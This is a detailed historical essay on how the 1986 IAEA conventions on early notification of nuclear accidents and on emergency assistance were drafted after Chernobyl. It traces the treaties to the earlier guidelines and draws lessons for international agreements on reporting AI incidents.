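# How the 1986 conventions on early notification of, and assistance in, nuclear accidents were drafted and adopted, and what that suggests for agreements on AI

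## What are the two conventions, and how long did they take to make?

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, governments wrote two treaties on nuclear accidents. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention) obliges a state to warn others of certain nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border. The Assistance Convention sets the terms on which states request and give help after an accident. Both were drafted at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its member states adopted the two texts on 26 September 1986, five months to the day after the accident.

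In April 1986 no multilateral treaty of this kind existed. The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only on 28 April, after monitoring stations in Sweden had detected the fallout. The main record of what followed is the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains the draft treaties and the minutes of the last day of drafting. That day, the expert from Luxembourg, which had no reactors but was close to a very large nuclear plant across its border, spoke of the "dangerous absence of a fixed mechanism" for co-operation between states.

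Governments adopted the two conventions only five months after the Chernobyl disaster. That speed makes the case attractive to anyone who wants governments to agree on reporting AI incidents, but how long the conventions took to make depends on when one starts counting.

### The duty to warn

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the treaty's seventeen articles, most of them procedural. The substantive provisions are Articles 1, 2, 3 and 5.

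Article 1 defines which accidents count. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity of the state, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. The list covers nuclear reactors "wherever located", the plants that make and reprocess reactor fuel, radioactive waste sites, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. It also covers radioisotopes (radioactive forms of chemical elements) used in medicine, farming, industry and research, or to power space objects. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. There must also be an actual or possible transboundary release (an escape into another state) that "could be of radiological safety significance" there. The drafters left that last phrase undefined.

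A fire at a reactor near a border could trigger the duty to notify before anything leaked, because a likely release is enough. A spill that could not reach another country would not trigger it, even if it badly hurt the plant's workers.

Once an accident passes these tests, Article 2 requires the state to "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected. It must tell them that the accident has happened, what kind it is, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then "promptly" supply whatever information it has that would help those states limit the harm. The convention doesn't define either term in hours. The state can notify those states directly or through the IAEA, which has its own duty under Article 4 to pass the warning on.

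Article 5 lists what the follow-up information has to include:

- the time and nature of the accident, its exact location where appropriate, and the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the general character of the release, with quantity, composition and height as far as practicable
- the weather and water conditions that forecasters need, and the results of environmental monitoring
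- the protective measures that the state has taken or planned outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time

The state has to provide only the data "then available" to it, so a government that does not yet know the cause must still send what it does know. It must send further information as the emergency develops. The state can also supply information in confidence, which limits what the recipients may do with it.

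Under Article 3, which is one sentence long, states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. These include accidents with nuclear weapons, which are not on Article 1's list. The Swiss expert described the problem that Article 3 solved as the key political problem of the meeting.

### Help on request

The Assistance Convention, whose official text is in the United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987), applies to any "nuclear accident or radiological emergency". It contains no list of facilities and does not require that an accident be significant for other countries. Egypt's expert noted at the end of the drafting that this made its scope wider than the notification treaty's.

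Under Article 2, a state that needs help may ask any other party for it, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began in another country. It specifies the kind and amount of help it needs or, if it cannot, works that out with whoever is assisting. Each state that receives the request must "promptly decide and notify" whether it is in a position to help, to what extent and on what terms, so a prompt refusal satisfies the article.

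Under the assistance convention, states request, offer and agree on help, but no state is obliged to provide it. When the American expert accepted the draft, he stated for the record that each party had the right to decide whether to request, offer or receive assistance. Article 1 contains the words "shall cooperate", which could suggest a broader duty, but he read them as referring to the forms of co-operation specified in the other articles. Article 2 supports his reading.

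The firm duties are mostly about preparation. Parties must tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts, equipment and materials they could make available to others, and on what financial terms. They must also name a contact point that other states can reach at any hour, as the Early Notification Convention requires too. The IAEA passes requests to states that may have the needed resources, and co-ordinates the help if the requesting state asks it to. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state stays in overall charge of the work on its own territory. Much of the remaining text deals with who pays, whether foreign helpers have immunity from local courts, and who compensates whom if the help causes damage.

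### How a draft becomes an obligation

Before Chernobyl, the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects, covering mutual emergency assistance in January 1984 and reportable events and information exchange in January 1985. Governments had no legal obligation to follow them. The IAEA's brief on nuclear safety law (IAEA, 2022) still distinguishes binding from non-binding instruments. The agency's code of conduct on radioactive sources, for example, is not binding, but the IAEA encourages states to make a political commitment to follow it by writing to the Director General.

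A treaty, by contrast, creates duties in international law, though only for states that consent to it. Sweden's expert told his colleagues that states joining the 1986 Early Notification Convention would accept a type of binding obligation that was new at the multilateral level.

Several bodies had to act before there was a treaty to consent to. On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of some three dozen member states that meets several times a year, decided to have government experts draft the agreements. Experts from 62 states drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, with ten international organisations also represented. The experts could not commit their governments, and the Australian expert remarked on the last day that countries' formal positions had to wait until governments had considered the outcome. The drafts went back to the Board, which on 22 September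 commended them to member states and sent them on to the General Conference. Every IAEA member has a seat in the Conference, which the chairman of the experts' meeting called the agency's "supreme policy-making organ". It normally meets once a year, but for these two treaties it held the first special session in its history, from 24 to 26 September.

The experts had approved their drafts by consensus, meaning that the chairman declares a text agreed, without a vote, if no delegation objects. A delegation can therefore accept a draft that its government does not intend to sign. Luxembourg's expert did not object to the assistance draft, but he told the meeting that his government was very unlikely to sign it because it did not make the state that caused the contamination pay. The IAEA's notice *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987), which lists signatures up to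 26 February 1987, does not include Luxembourg.

Adoption settles a treaty's wording. Each state then decides whether to join, usually in two steps. Signature shows that a government supports the text and, as a rule, intends to join. Ratification, which often requires parliamentary approval, is the state's formal consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force once enough states have consented, and its obligations begin later for states that consent after that.

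A state may sign a treaty long before it is bound by it. Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Australia signed on 26 September 1986, ratified on 22 September 1987 and was bound from 23 October 1987, almost thirteen months after signing. Afghanistan signed on the same day as Australia, but the database records no ratification. The 1986 conventions also let a government consent by signature alone, if it did not make its signature subject to ratification, and a few states did this. Each convention would enter into force thirty days after three states had consented.

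### The calendar

| Date | Event | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | IAEA expert groups on guidelines begin to meet | |
| January 1984 | IAEA publishes the assistance guidelines | |
| January 1985 | IAEA publishes the notification guidelines | |
| 26 April 1986 | Reactor accident at Chernobyl | 0 |
| 21 May 1986 | Board of Governors calls for government experts to draft agreements | 25 |
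| 21 July 1986 | Experts' meeting opens in Vienna | 86 |
| 15 August 1986 | Experts approve both drafts by consensus | 111 |
| 22 September 1986 | Board commends the drafts and sends them to the General Conference | 149 |
| 26 September 1986 | Special session adopts both conventions | 153 |
| 27 October 1986 | Early Notification Convention enters into force | 184 |
| 26 February 1987 | Assistance Convention enters into force | 306 |

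"About four months" is accurate only for the 128 days from the Board's decision to adoption. That is a reasonable measure of how quickly governments can finish a treaty once they have told someone to write it. Counting from the accident gives 153 days, because governments took 25 days to issue a mandate.

Those who took part in the experts' meeting counted only the time they spent drafting. Finland's expert spoke of the "exceedingly short time of four weeks", and the chairman called it a "remarkably short time" for a task of that nature. The meeting lasted 26 days, counting the first and the last, which is about a fifth of the time between mandate and adoption. It opened two months after the Board's decision and ended six weeks before adoption. The adopted notification treaty matches the draft of 15 August article for article, with the blank dates filled in, so governments did nearly all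 their bargaining over its wording during the meeting or before it.

The writing began before those 26 days, because the experts started from drafts that IAEA staff had prepared. The Australian expert called these drafts "invaluable". His Chilean colleague thought the final versions were more comprehensive and better reflected what delegations wanted.

The last two rows of the table show when the obligations took effect. The Early Notification Convention entered into force 184 days after the accident, after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had consented to it by signature, according to the treaty series of the United Nations (1986). The Assistance Convention took 306 days. It received its third consent only on 26 January 1987 and entered into force 153 days after its adoption, which had itself come 153 days after the accident. Even then, only a handful of states had legal duties under either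 treaty. OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties to the first treaty, and OECD NEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 to the second, each including four international organisations.

The longest count, more than four years, starts in June 1982, when experts first met to discuss what became the guidelines. The count could start even earlier. The American expert reminded the 1986 meeting that his government had made a proposal in 1981, and the Austrian expert reminded it that his delegation had pressed the IAEA in 1979 to pay more attention to the cross-border effects of nuclear facilities. The American thought the international community had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the few months before the meeting.

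## How much of the text existed before Chernobyl?

The IAEA had published the core provisions of both treaties before the accident, in its guidelines of 1984 and 1985. The treaties' main articles follow those guidelines closely, in places word for word. The guidelines were not binding, and some European governments had doubted the need for a treaty when the United States proposed one in 1981. The guidelines also dealt at length with how neighbouring states should prepare together for an accident, but the drafters kept very little of that in the treaties.

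### Agreements and models, 1963 to 1982

The idea of a formal agreement on help after a nuclear accident was more than twenty years old when Chernobyl happened. In *Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance*, an article in the IAEA's bulletin, agency staff members Collins, Emmerson and Phuong (1986) wrote that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden concluded the first such agreement in 1963, with the IAEA as a party. It took effect for Denmark, Norway and Sweden in 1964 and for Finland in 1965.

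In 1964 the General Conference asked the Board of Governors to encourage more agreements of this type between member states and the agency. A committee of experts drafted provisions in 1965, and a committee of the whole Board revised them in 1966. In February 1967 the Board received finished models, one for two states and one for several. At the Board's request, the IAEA sent them to its members that June as guidance.

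From 1967, any government that wanted an emergency agreement with its neighbours and the IAEA had one to copy, but none seems to have done so. In September 1986 the Nordic agreement was still the only such agreement between the agency and member states.

Instead, eleven European states made bilateral agreements with neighbours on early notification, information exchange and mutual help between 1977 and 1982: Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Switzerland and West Germany. France's agreements with Switzerland (1979) and West Germany (1981) were broader than the 1986 treaty would be. They covered any event that might have radiological effects across the border, and exempted only information that was secret for military reasons. So France, a nuclear-weapon state, had already accepted a very broad duty to inform two of its neighbours.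 Czechoslovakia was the only Soviet ally among the eleven states, and the Soviet Union itself was not one of them.

### From Three Mile Island to the guidelines

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Asculai and Collins, who both worked on nuclear safety for the IAEA, wrote that the accident prompted the Board and the agency's staff to begin an initiative that led to two documents, presumably the two sets of guidelines.

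After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the number of technical specialists on the site grew from 10 to almost 2,000 within two weeks, according to *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress. People from Italy, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan worked on the recovery. American officials learned afterwards that similar incidents had occurred at a Swiss plant in 1974 and an Ohio plant in 1977, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not been able to learn from either.

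Austria pressed the IAEA in 1979 on the cross-border effects of nuclear plants. It was also seeking agreements with all its neighbours to create what its expert, in the IAEA's record of the 1986 drafting, called a form of safety zone around the country.

In 1981 the United States proposed a treaty, which GAO described as a convention on the legal terms for one country to give another emergency help after a major nuclear accident. That is the subject of the later Assistance Convention, not the Early Notification Convention. In GAO's 1985 report, the State Department still listed as an open legal question whether a country had any duty to notify others of an accident.

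American officials wanted governments to settle four points before an accident happened:

- who would be liable if the helpers' work or advice caused damage
- whether authorities in the receiving country could tax or seize the helpers' equipment
- who would direct the foreign teams
- who would pay for them

Liability worried the officials most. A foreign engineer might give the operator advice that made the accident worse, and the people harmed might sue the engineer's government. The officials doubted that any country would send help without a guarantee against such claims.

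Some European governments questioned whether a convention was necessary. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States then worked out a compromise, which the Board adopted on 24 February 1982. The Board asked the IAEA to convene experts from any interested member state to study the most appropriate way of meeting the need for mutual assistance, so a treaty was now only one option.

Fifty-four experts from 31 member states and two international organisations met from 28 June to 2 July 1982. An IAEA report from that July contained 56 countries' replies to a questionnaire on the help they would need after a major radiation accident. Forty-four said they might need some help from other countries. The other twelve believed their own resources would be adequate, although some added that certain large accidents would be too much for them as well.

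These replies were evidence of demand for help, but not of much demand for a treaty. A country that expected to receive help had less reason to worry about liability and immunity than a country that expected to send it. The IAEA also estimated that substantial resources would take two to three days to arrive from abroad, so every country had to be able to manage the first phase of an accident alone.

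The experts accepted the substance of the American position but did not recommend a convention, because one could take considerable time to write and win acceptance. They recommended instead that the IAEA publish the terms as an information circular, a document that the agency sends to its members. States could use the circular as a model for bilateral or regional agreements, and two states without an agreement could adopt its terms during an emergency. Collins and Emmerson's *The Agency's role in emergency planning and preparedness for nuclear accidents* describes the experts' other main recommendation, which was to work out the special planning that states needed where an accident in one might seriously affect another. The notification guidelines began as part of this planning work.

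The Board approved the recommendations in September 1982. Experts from 22 member states then wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) at a meeting from 25 to 29 April 1983. For the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), 19 member states sent experts or observers to meetings in May 1984. These included all five nuclear-weapon states except China, so the Soviet Union took part in writing advice on warning neighbours two years before it failed to warn its own neighbours about Chernobyl. All 19 states except South Africa also took part in the 1986 experts' meeting.

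### Why the work stopped at guidelines

The American expert was right that governments had not been ready for a treaty until 1986, but he did not explain why.

In May 1985, the State Department commented on a draft of GAO's report. It wrote that American efforts between 1981 and 1984 had made clear that other governments were not prepared to negotiate a worldwide convention on assistance. Many thought such a convention would intrude on matters within their domestic jurisdiction, such as the regulation of nuclear safety. The department disagreed, but less than a year before the Chernobyl accident it saw "no prospect of an imminent change in this situation".

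GAO recorded that IAEA members also worried about the liabilities that states might incur under a convention, and about the time and effort needed to negotiate and ratify one. The worry about time looks weak in hindsight. Experts wrote the assistance guidelines in five days and both 1986 treaties in four weeks. Drafting was quick once governments wanted a text. The slow part was taking the guidelines through a study group, Board approval, a second expert group and publication, which took from June 1982 to January 1985.

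The United States had also lost much of its interest in a treaty. The State Department did not think it could get better terms in a convention than the guidelines already contained. It recommended that American agencies insist on those terms before sending help, which it believed would fully protect American interests, and reported that the United States had already proposed using them in one case. This position made sense for a country that expected mostly to give help, since most of the world's reactors were of American design.

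The same method could not work for notification. A state asked for help can withhold it until the other side accepts its conditions, but a state that wants a warning has nothing comparable to withhold, because by the time it learns of the accident the warning is already late. Only a commitment made beforehand could give it any assurance, and in 1985 nobody was pressing hard for such a commitment.

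Collins and colleagues blamed habit as much as law for the neglect of IAEA guidance. They wrote that people usually thought the guidance was good to have in case anyone needed it, but that probably nobody ever would, so it sat on shelves in libraries and offices. They said countries applied the advice unevenly rather than ignoring it altogether, and they thought legal instruments would make the most important parts better known and compulsory for the parties. Although they were writing after Chernobyl, as staff of the agency whose advice had been neglected, their account fits what had happened to the model agreements of 1967.

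Distrust between East and West held up a related project in the same years. From 1983 the IAEA ran a trial system through which countries reported unusual events at their power plants, so that operators elsewhere could learn from them. Western countries already had such a system in the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of 24 industrialised states. GAO reported that the United States held back from the IAEA's version, partly to avoid duplication and partly because its officials did not want to hand over costly analyses until the Soviet Union committed to contributing something meaningful in return. The Soviet Union agreed in 1983 to take part. That September it reported a serious accident for the first time, a 1982 fire at a plant in Soviet Armenia that had disabled both the plant's controls and its safety controls. GAO did not link this dispute to the fate of the convention, but the dispute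 shows how American officials expected the Soviet Union to behave in a scheme that depended on each side reporting its own failures.

All of these explanations have gaps. GAO relied on documents and on interviews with American officials and IAEA and NEA staff. It reported European governments' reasons for doubting the need for a treaty at second hand, and did not name those governments. Most of the reasons also concern assistance, and neither GAO nor Collins and colleagues explained separately why the advice on warning other countries had not become a binding duty. The objection about domestic jurisdiction would apply to such a duty at least as strongly, because a government would have to disclose what had gone wrong in its own plants, whereas foreign helpers come only when invited.

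### How the notification guidelines became articles

According to Collins and colleagues, the Board instructed the drafters of both treaties on 21 May 1986 to take the guidelines into account. IAEA staff prepared working drafts between the guidelines and the treaties, so the government experts did not make every change. The table compares the 1985 notification guidelines with the text the experts approved on 15 August.

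| Subject | 1985 notification guidelines | Early Notification Convention | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events count | Paragraph 3.1: an actual or potential release that "might transcend or has transcended" a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Article 1: a release that "has resulted or may result" in a transboundary release that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state | Adds a list of facilities and activities |
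| When to warn | Paragraph 3.3: notify "forthwith" when the operator's plan alerts outside authorities and a planning zone crosses the border | Article 2: "forthwith notify" states that are or may be affected, and the IAEA | Drops the planning-zone trigger, adds the IAEA |
| What to report | Paragraph 4.3.2: seven items | Article 5: the same seven, plus the cause, the exact location and the predicted behaviour of the release | Longer and more exact |
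| Confidentiality | Paragraph 4.3.4: preserve the confidentiality of all information exchanged | Article 5: use the information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence | Reverses the default |
| Contact points | Paragraphs 4.2.1 and 4.2.2: name contacts who are available "on a 24-hour basis" | Article 7: name contacts who are available continuously | IAEA keeps the list |
| Agreements between neighbours | Paragraph 2.1: states may wish to consider them | Article 9: states may consider them | Almost none |

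The phrase "radiological safety significance" dates from the May 1984 meeting. Several delegations complained in 1986 that it was undefined. The guidelines had not defined it either, but the omission did less harm there because the 1984 experts had given the phrase only as a general opinion and had then added a test for practical use.

The IAEA's paragraph 3.3 describes that test. The operator of a nuclear plant has an emergency plan that sorts emergencies into categories and, in the more serious ones, requires the operator to alert the authorities outside the site. The plant is surrounded by emergency planning zones, for which the authorities prepare protective measures in advance. If one of those zones extends into a neighbouring country, that country's authorities should get the news at once. Nobody has to estimate how much radioactivity will escape or decide whether it will matter abroad.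 The experts expected that such warnings would normally go out before anyone had to shelter or leave home.

The treaty kept the undefined phrase but dropped the test. The government where the accident happens therefore has to judge whether a release is likely to cross the border and whether it could be significant on the other side, neither of which it had to judge under the test.

The planning-zone test would not have helped in April 1986, because Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign border and no planning zone around it reached another country. The 1984 experts wrote their guidelines for "neighbouring States", and Sweden, where monitoring stations first picked up the fallout, does not border Ukraine. A treaty for the whole world needed a wider criterion, which paragraph 3.1 of the guidelines provided. But the drafters could have kept the planning-zone rule as well.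 The guidelines treated it as one of several sufficient reasons to notify, and paragraph 3.4 left states free to add more. For a plant close to a border, such a rule in the treaty would have removed most of the discretion over whether to notify.

The list in Article 5 comes almost entirely from the guidelines, including the updates that continue until the emergency ends. The treaty adds the assumed or established cause, which the 1984 experts had not asked for, and divides the "characteristics of the release" into quantity, composition and effective height. Forecasters need this information to calculate where a plume will go.

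The change in confidentiality may matter more than the extra items. Under the guidelines, a neighbour that received data about an accident was supposed to keep all of it confidential, which suited a private channel between two authorities that knew each other. Under the treaty, the recipient can publish the data or pass it on unless the sender supplied it in confidence. The IAEA also supplies the information to any party, member state or relevant international organisation that asks for it.

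Article 7 provides for round-the-clock contact points but includes little of the 1984 experts' advice on making them work. The experts had wanted procedures for checking that a notification was genuine, several independent means of communication, lists of deputies with telephone numbers, and frequent tests of the lines. They had also wanted neighbours with different languages to work out in advance a practical way to communicate. The treaty requires a state to report changes in its contact details promptly, but does not require anyone to test them.

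### What the drafters left out

The guidelines covered reportable events, information exchange and integrated planning. The treaty includes only reporting and exchange, and applies only after an accident has begun.

Under the IAEA's paragraph 4.3.1, neighbours would have exchanged information beforehand on the characteristics and possible impact of each plant, emergency regulations and plans, the terrain and weather around the site, the measuring equipment on each side and the population in the planning zones. A government with this information could interpret a short first message quickly, but under the treaty it may receive the same message without any background.

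The chapter on integrated planning went further. The authorities of the affected states would consult one another on the relevant parts of their emergency plans and review them jointly at regular intervals. They would test the joint plan in exercises and correct its faults together. They would compare how they measured radiation and interpreted the results, agree on the extent of their planning zones, and adopt compatible standards for protective measures, so that people on both sides of a border would get similar protection. The experts also considered letting monitoring teams cross the border quickly and evacuating people through the neighbouring country, with food, reception centres and identification passes provided.

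Large emergency exercises were possible but took a lot of resources. Collins and Emmerson described one that the IAEA observed in November 1982 at the Krško plant in Yugoslavia. It lasted two days and involved about 70,000 people to varying degrees, with some 180 response groups on and off the site. That exercise took place within one country. A joint one would have required two governments to commit such resources and reveal their weaknesses to each other.

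The Early Notification Convention made none of this a duty, and some delegations objected. At the final meeting in 1986, Argentina's expert noted that the draft clearly did not reflect all the recommendations in the guidelines, naming the chapters on reportable events and integrated planning. He wanted technical committees to continue the work. Iran's expert tried to keep a small part of it by proposing that Article 9, which merely permits states to conclude further agreements, mention "advance emergency response planning" as a possible subject. When some experts had difficulty with the word "emergency", he offered to delete it. According to his account in the IAEA's record, only the American expert opposed the proposal, which Iran's expert then withdrew.

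Argentina, Iran and the United States had all sent people to the 1984 meeting that produced the chapter on planning, so the American delegation was familiar with the idea. At the 1986 meeting, Iran's expert said that notification would be useful and effective only if states had made plans in advance. The American expert later argued that Article 9 already allowed states to make any arrangements they found useful, and that the convention was fully adequate without additional ones.

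Each had a point. A joint plan concerns a particular plant and a particular border, so a treaty open to every state could hardly prescribe its contents. Sweden's expert expected bilateral or regional agreements to supply exact trigger levels, joint emergency planning and co-ordinated training. But the treaty left neighbours as free not to plan as before, and the previous two decades gave little reason to think that most of them would plan unprompted. The clause Iran proposed would have obliged no one, so its rejection shows how little the United States wanted the treaty to deal with domestic preparation.

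### The assistance guidelines

The Assistance Convention draws even more on the IAEA's 1984 guidelines. After an introduction, the guidelines have nine sections, covering control of the work, contact points, public statements and confidential information, costs, liability, immunities, property, termination and disputes. All nine reappear in the treaty, mostly in a similar order. The State Department had told GAO in 1985 that the guidelines reflected the substance of the American proposal for a convention, so the treaty can be traced back through the guidelines to that proposal.

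The division of authority barely changed between the guidelines and the treaty. In both, the requesting state has overall control on its territory, while the assisting side names a person who keeps immediate charge of its own people and equipment. Either side may ask to end the assistance after consulting the other. The guidelines also stated that accepting their provisions did not oblige a state to request, accept, offer or provide assistance. The treaty has no such sentence, which may be why the American expert put the same point on record in August 1986.

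The 1986 drafters changed the guidelines' terms on money and liability, with some changes favouring the requesting state and others the helper. Under the guidelines, the requesting state should reimburse the helper's costs unless the two agreed otherwise. The treaty still allows reimbursement, but it also expressly allows free help and requires the assisting state to consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants. Both texts protect helpers from liability but leave room for compensation under other agreements or national law. The treaty adds an exception for wilful misconduct, but also requires the requesting state to compensate the helper for deaths, injuries and lost equipment. It replaces the general advice to grant "necessary" privileges with specific immunities from arrest, lawsuits and taxes.

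The treaty requires states to answer requests for help promptly and to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available. Neither requirement was in the guidelines. The guidelines gave the IAEA little to do beyond keeping a list of contacts, whereas under the treaty it passes on requests, can co-ordinate the help, and assists states that want to prepare emergency plans or train their staff.

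The main provisions dropped were again those on planning. Paragraph 3.3 of the guidelines advised a state that might need help and a state that might give it to write a joint contingency plan, keep it up to date and consult on it periodically. A technical annex listed the specialists, instruments and aircraft that a team might bring. It also warned that help would be most effective if the national emergency plan already included it and if the authorities tested that plan from time to time. The assistance convention contains neither the advice on a joint plan nor the annex. On the last day of drafting, Turkey's expert remarked that most delegations had come to Vienna expecting the convention to include more on contingency planning.

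## How did governments get from the accident to agreed drafts by 15 August?

When the experts met in Vienna on 21 July, twelve weeks after the accident, they had a mandate, two working drafts and a date on which ministers expected to adopt the result. Most of the politics had taken place in the first four weeks.

### Who asked for a treaty

Governments began to ask for a treaty in early May, while Soviet crews were still trying to contain the damaged reactor. On 5 May, at their yearly summit in Tokyo, the leaders of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada issued a joint statement on Chernobyl. They complained that the Soviet Union had not supplied information promptly, and urged states to soon conclude a convention requiring its parties to report accidents with possible effects across borders and to exchange information about them. On emergency help, they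 only encouraged the work the IAEA was already doing.

Australia asked for both treaties at about the same time. According to the IAEA's record of the last day of drafting, Australia's expert claimed that his government had played a major role in launching the negotiations in early May and in bringing them to the Board of Governors. Australia wanted the agreements to be as comprehensive as possible and to have the support of as many states as possible, but these aims turned out to conflict.

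On 7 May Belgium's foreign minister, Leo Tindemans, took a proposal to the European Community. A radioactive cloud had reached Belgium from the accident, 2,000 km away. According to the IAEA's minutes of the September special session, the Belgian delegate said his government had learned that states had no organised way of exchanging information, did not co-operate enough on standards for contaminated food, and had no common safety criteria for nuclear plants.

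These calls embarrassed the Soviet Union more than anyone, but its government did not resist them. Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who was the IAEA's Director General, visited in early May. On 10 May, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported Blix as saying that the Soviet Union had said it would discuss a worldwide early-warning system for releases that could affect other countries. The emergency was far from over, and the same dispatch reported that officials in Kiev were closing schools ten days early so that about 250,000 children could leave for summer camps.

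On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, including prompt warning of accidents and mutual help. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, cites a Board paper dated 20 May for this proposal, so the governors had it a day before they met. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), Austria's chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, proposed in a speech to his parliament on 15 May that two conventions be concluded quickly, one on early notification and one on assistance.

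Most of these accounts come from governments describing their own part, so the dates are more useful than the accounts for judging who deserves the credit. Between 5 and 15 May the Western leaders, neutral Austria and the Soviet Union all publicly asked for international arrangements on warning, so by 21 May nobody had to persuade the Board to take up the subject. West Germany's contribution was mostly procedural. In August, Austria's expert commended West Germany for urging both an extra session of the Board and a special session of the General Conference. Without the extra session, the Board would probably have dealt with the matter at its June meeting, about three weeks later.

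### Why they wanted one

Much of the pressure came from the public. Ireland's expert told the IAEA meeting in August that Chernobyl had made governments, scientists and the public fully aware that an accident could have serious effects far away. He thought this explained why the experts had finished so quickly. His American colleague argued that it would be irresponsible to leave Vienna without conventions that many national leaders had called for and the world's public wanted.

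A duty to warn could also help governments limit alarm at home. The Swiss expert pointed out that a government with early information could counter misleading and speculative media reports and reassure people. He thought the state that had the accident would benefit too, because an early warning would help it make arrangements for its own tourist trade and commercial interests. This argument applied to every government, including those whose reactors might fail.

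Many delegations were worried about the future of nuclear power. According to the IAEA's minutes, Indonesia's delegate told the special session that the accident had dealt a "near-fatal blow" to nuclear energy, and that both the industry's future and some developing countries' access to a cheap source of power were at stake. In August, Italy's expert had said that governments had to take effective international measures to make nuclear energy more acceptable, and that Italy would find it difficult to go on developing nuclear power without public support. Poland's expert called the conventions necessary for the further development of nuclear energy.

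The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which resident diplomats in Vienna prepared for the special session, shows the same priority. Its first point is that nuclear power will continue to be an important source of energy, and the conventions come near the end. Twenty years later, three of the agency's lawyers gave the same explanation in the joint report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA. They wrote that the "international nuclear community" urgently closed the main legal gaps to rebuild confidence in the safety of nuclear energy.

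Austria is the exception. Its voters had rejected nuclear power stations in a 1978 referendum, and its foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, told the IAEA's special session that it was high time to leave the path of nuclear energy. For Austria, the conventions offered some protection during the transition to other sources. Governments that hoped to save nuclear power and governments that hoped to end it could therefore support the same two texts without first having to convince each other.

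The idea that the Soviet leadership wanted to repair trust rests mostly on timing. It proposed a warning system within three weeks of an accident that it had been slow to announce, and three months later its expert presented the two drafts as the first steps towards the regime that Gorbachev had suggested. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported on 27 September that Boris Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, had told reporters that the delay occurred because the authorities had failed to understand the scale of the accident or to realise that contamination would cross the border. This explanation allowed the Soviet government to accept a duty to warn without admitting that it had deliberately kept silent. The newspaper noted that Soviet authorities had not made clear whether the new agreement would have made any difference in April.

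### The mandate

According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a survey of treaties in the IAEA's bulletin, the Board wanted the two texts drafted "on an urgent basis". Italy's expert later quoted the Board's description of the first, which was to cover "early notification and comprehensive information about nuclear accidents with possible transboundary effects". In a June agenda note, the IAEA described the second as an agreement on emergency response and assistance in the event of a nuclear accident.

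The Board's wording left nearly everything open, including how serious an accident had to be and which facilities it had to involve. It required only that the accident might have effects across a border. In August, Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed that states should also have to report any accident that led them to take emergency measures for their own population. Some experts objected that this went beyond the Board's mandate. Italy's expert replied that a decision on a whole set of measures, taken in response to public opinion, could hardly count as a precise mandate. He added that the Board had not mentioned the radiological significance of the effects, a condition his opponents were willing to accept in the draft.

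Both arguments are fair readings of the same dozen words. The vague mandate let the Board decide quickly in May, but it postponed the disagreement until July and August, when people met to negotiate the wording.

The Board was more selective about which subjects the treaties would cover. The two treaties dealt with only one of the three problems Belgium had identified, the exchange of information, and left out most of what Austria wanted. In September Jankowitsch was still asking for universally accepted safety standards, a way of checking that states obeyed them, and legal means for foreign victims to claim compensation. Each would have made governments answer to others for how they built or ran their reactors, or pay for the consequences. The draft of the special session's final document reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants.

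The agency handled the causes of the accident separately, in a review meeting with Soviet experts from 25 to 29 August and in an expanded programme of safety work. The drafters finished ten days before that meeting began, so they wrote both treaties before the Soviet Union had explained in detail to the agency's members what had gone wrong. They could do so because a state's duty to report an accident does not depend on its cause. A treaty on the design or operation of reactors would have had to wait for the review, and probably for long arguments about its findings.

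### Working drafts and a fixed date

IAEA staff had two months, from 21 May to 21 July, to prepare texts, and could draw on the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. According to lawyers writing for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, members had foreseen this use when they settled for advisory guidelines after Three Mile Island.

The two working drafts, which the IAEA later printed in a volume of documents on the negotiation, were titled "Agreement on early notification of a nuclear accident" and "Agreement on assistance in the event of nuclear accidents and radiological emergencies". The experts renamed them conventions, a common name for treaties that many states may join, but the new name did not change their legal force.

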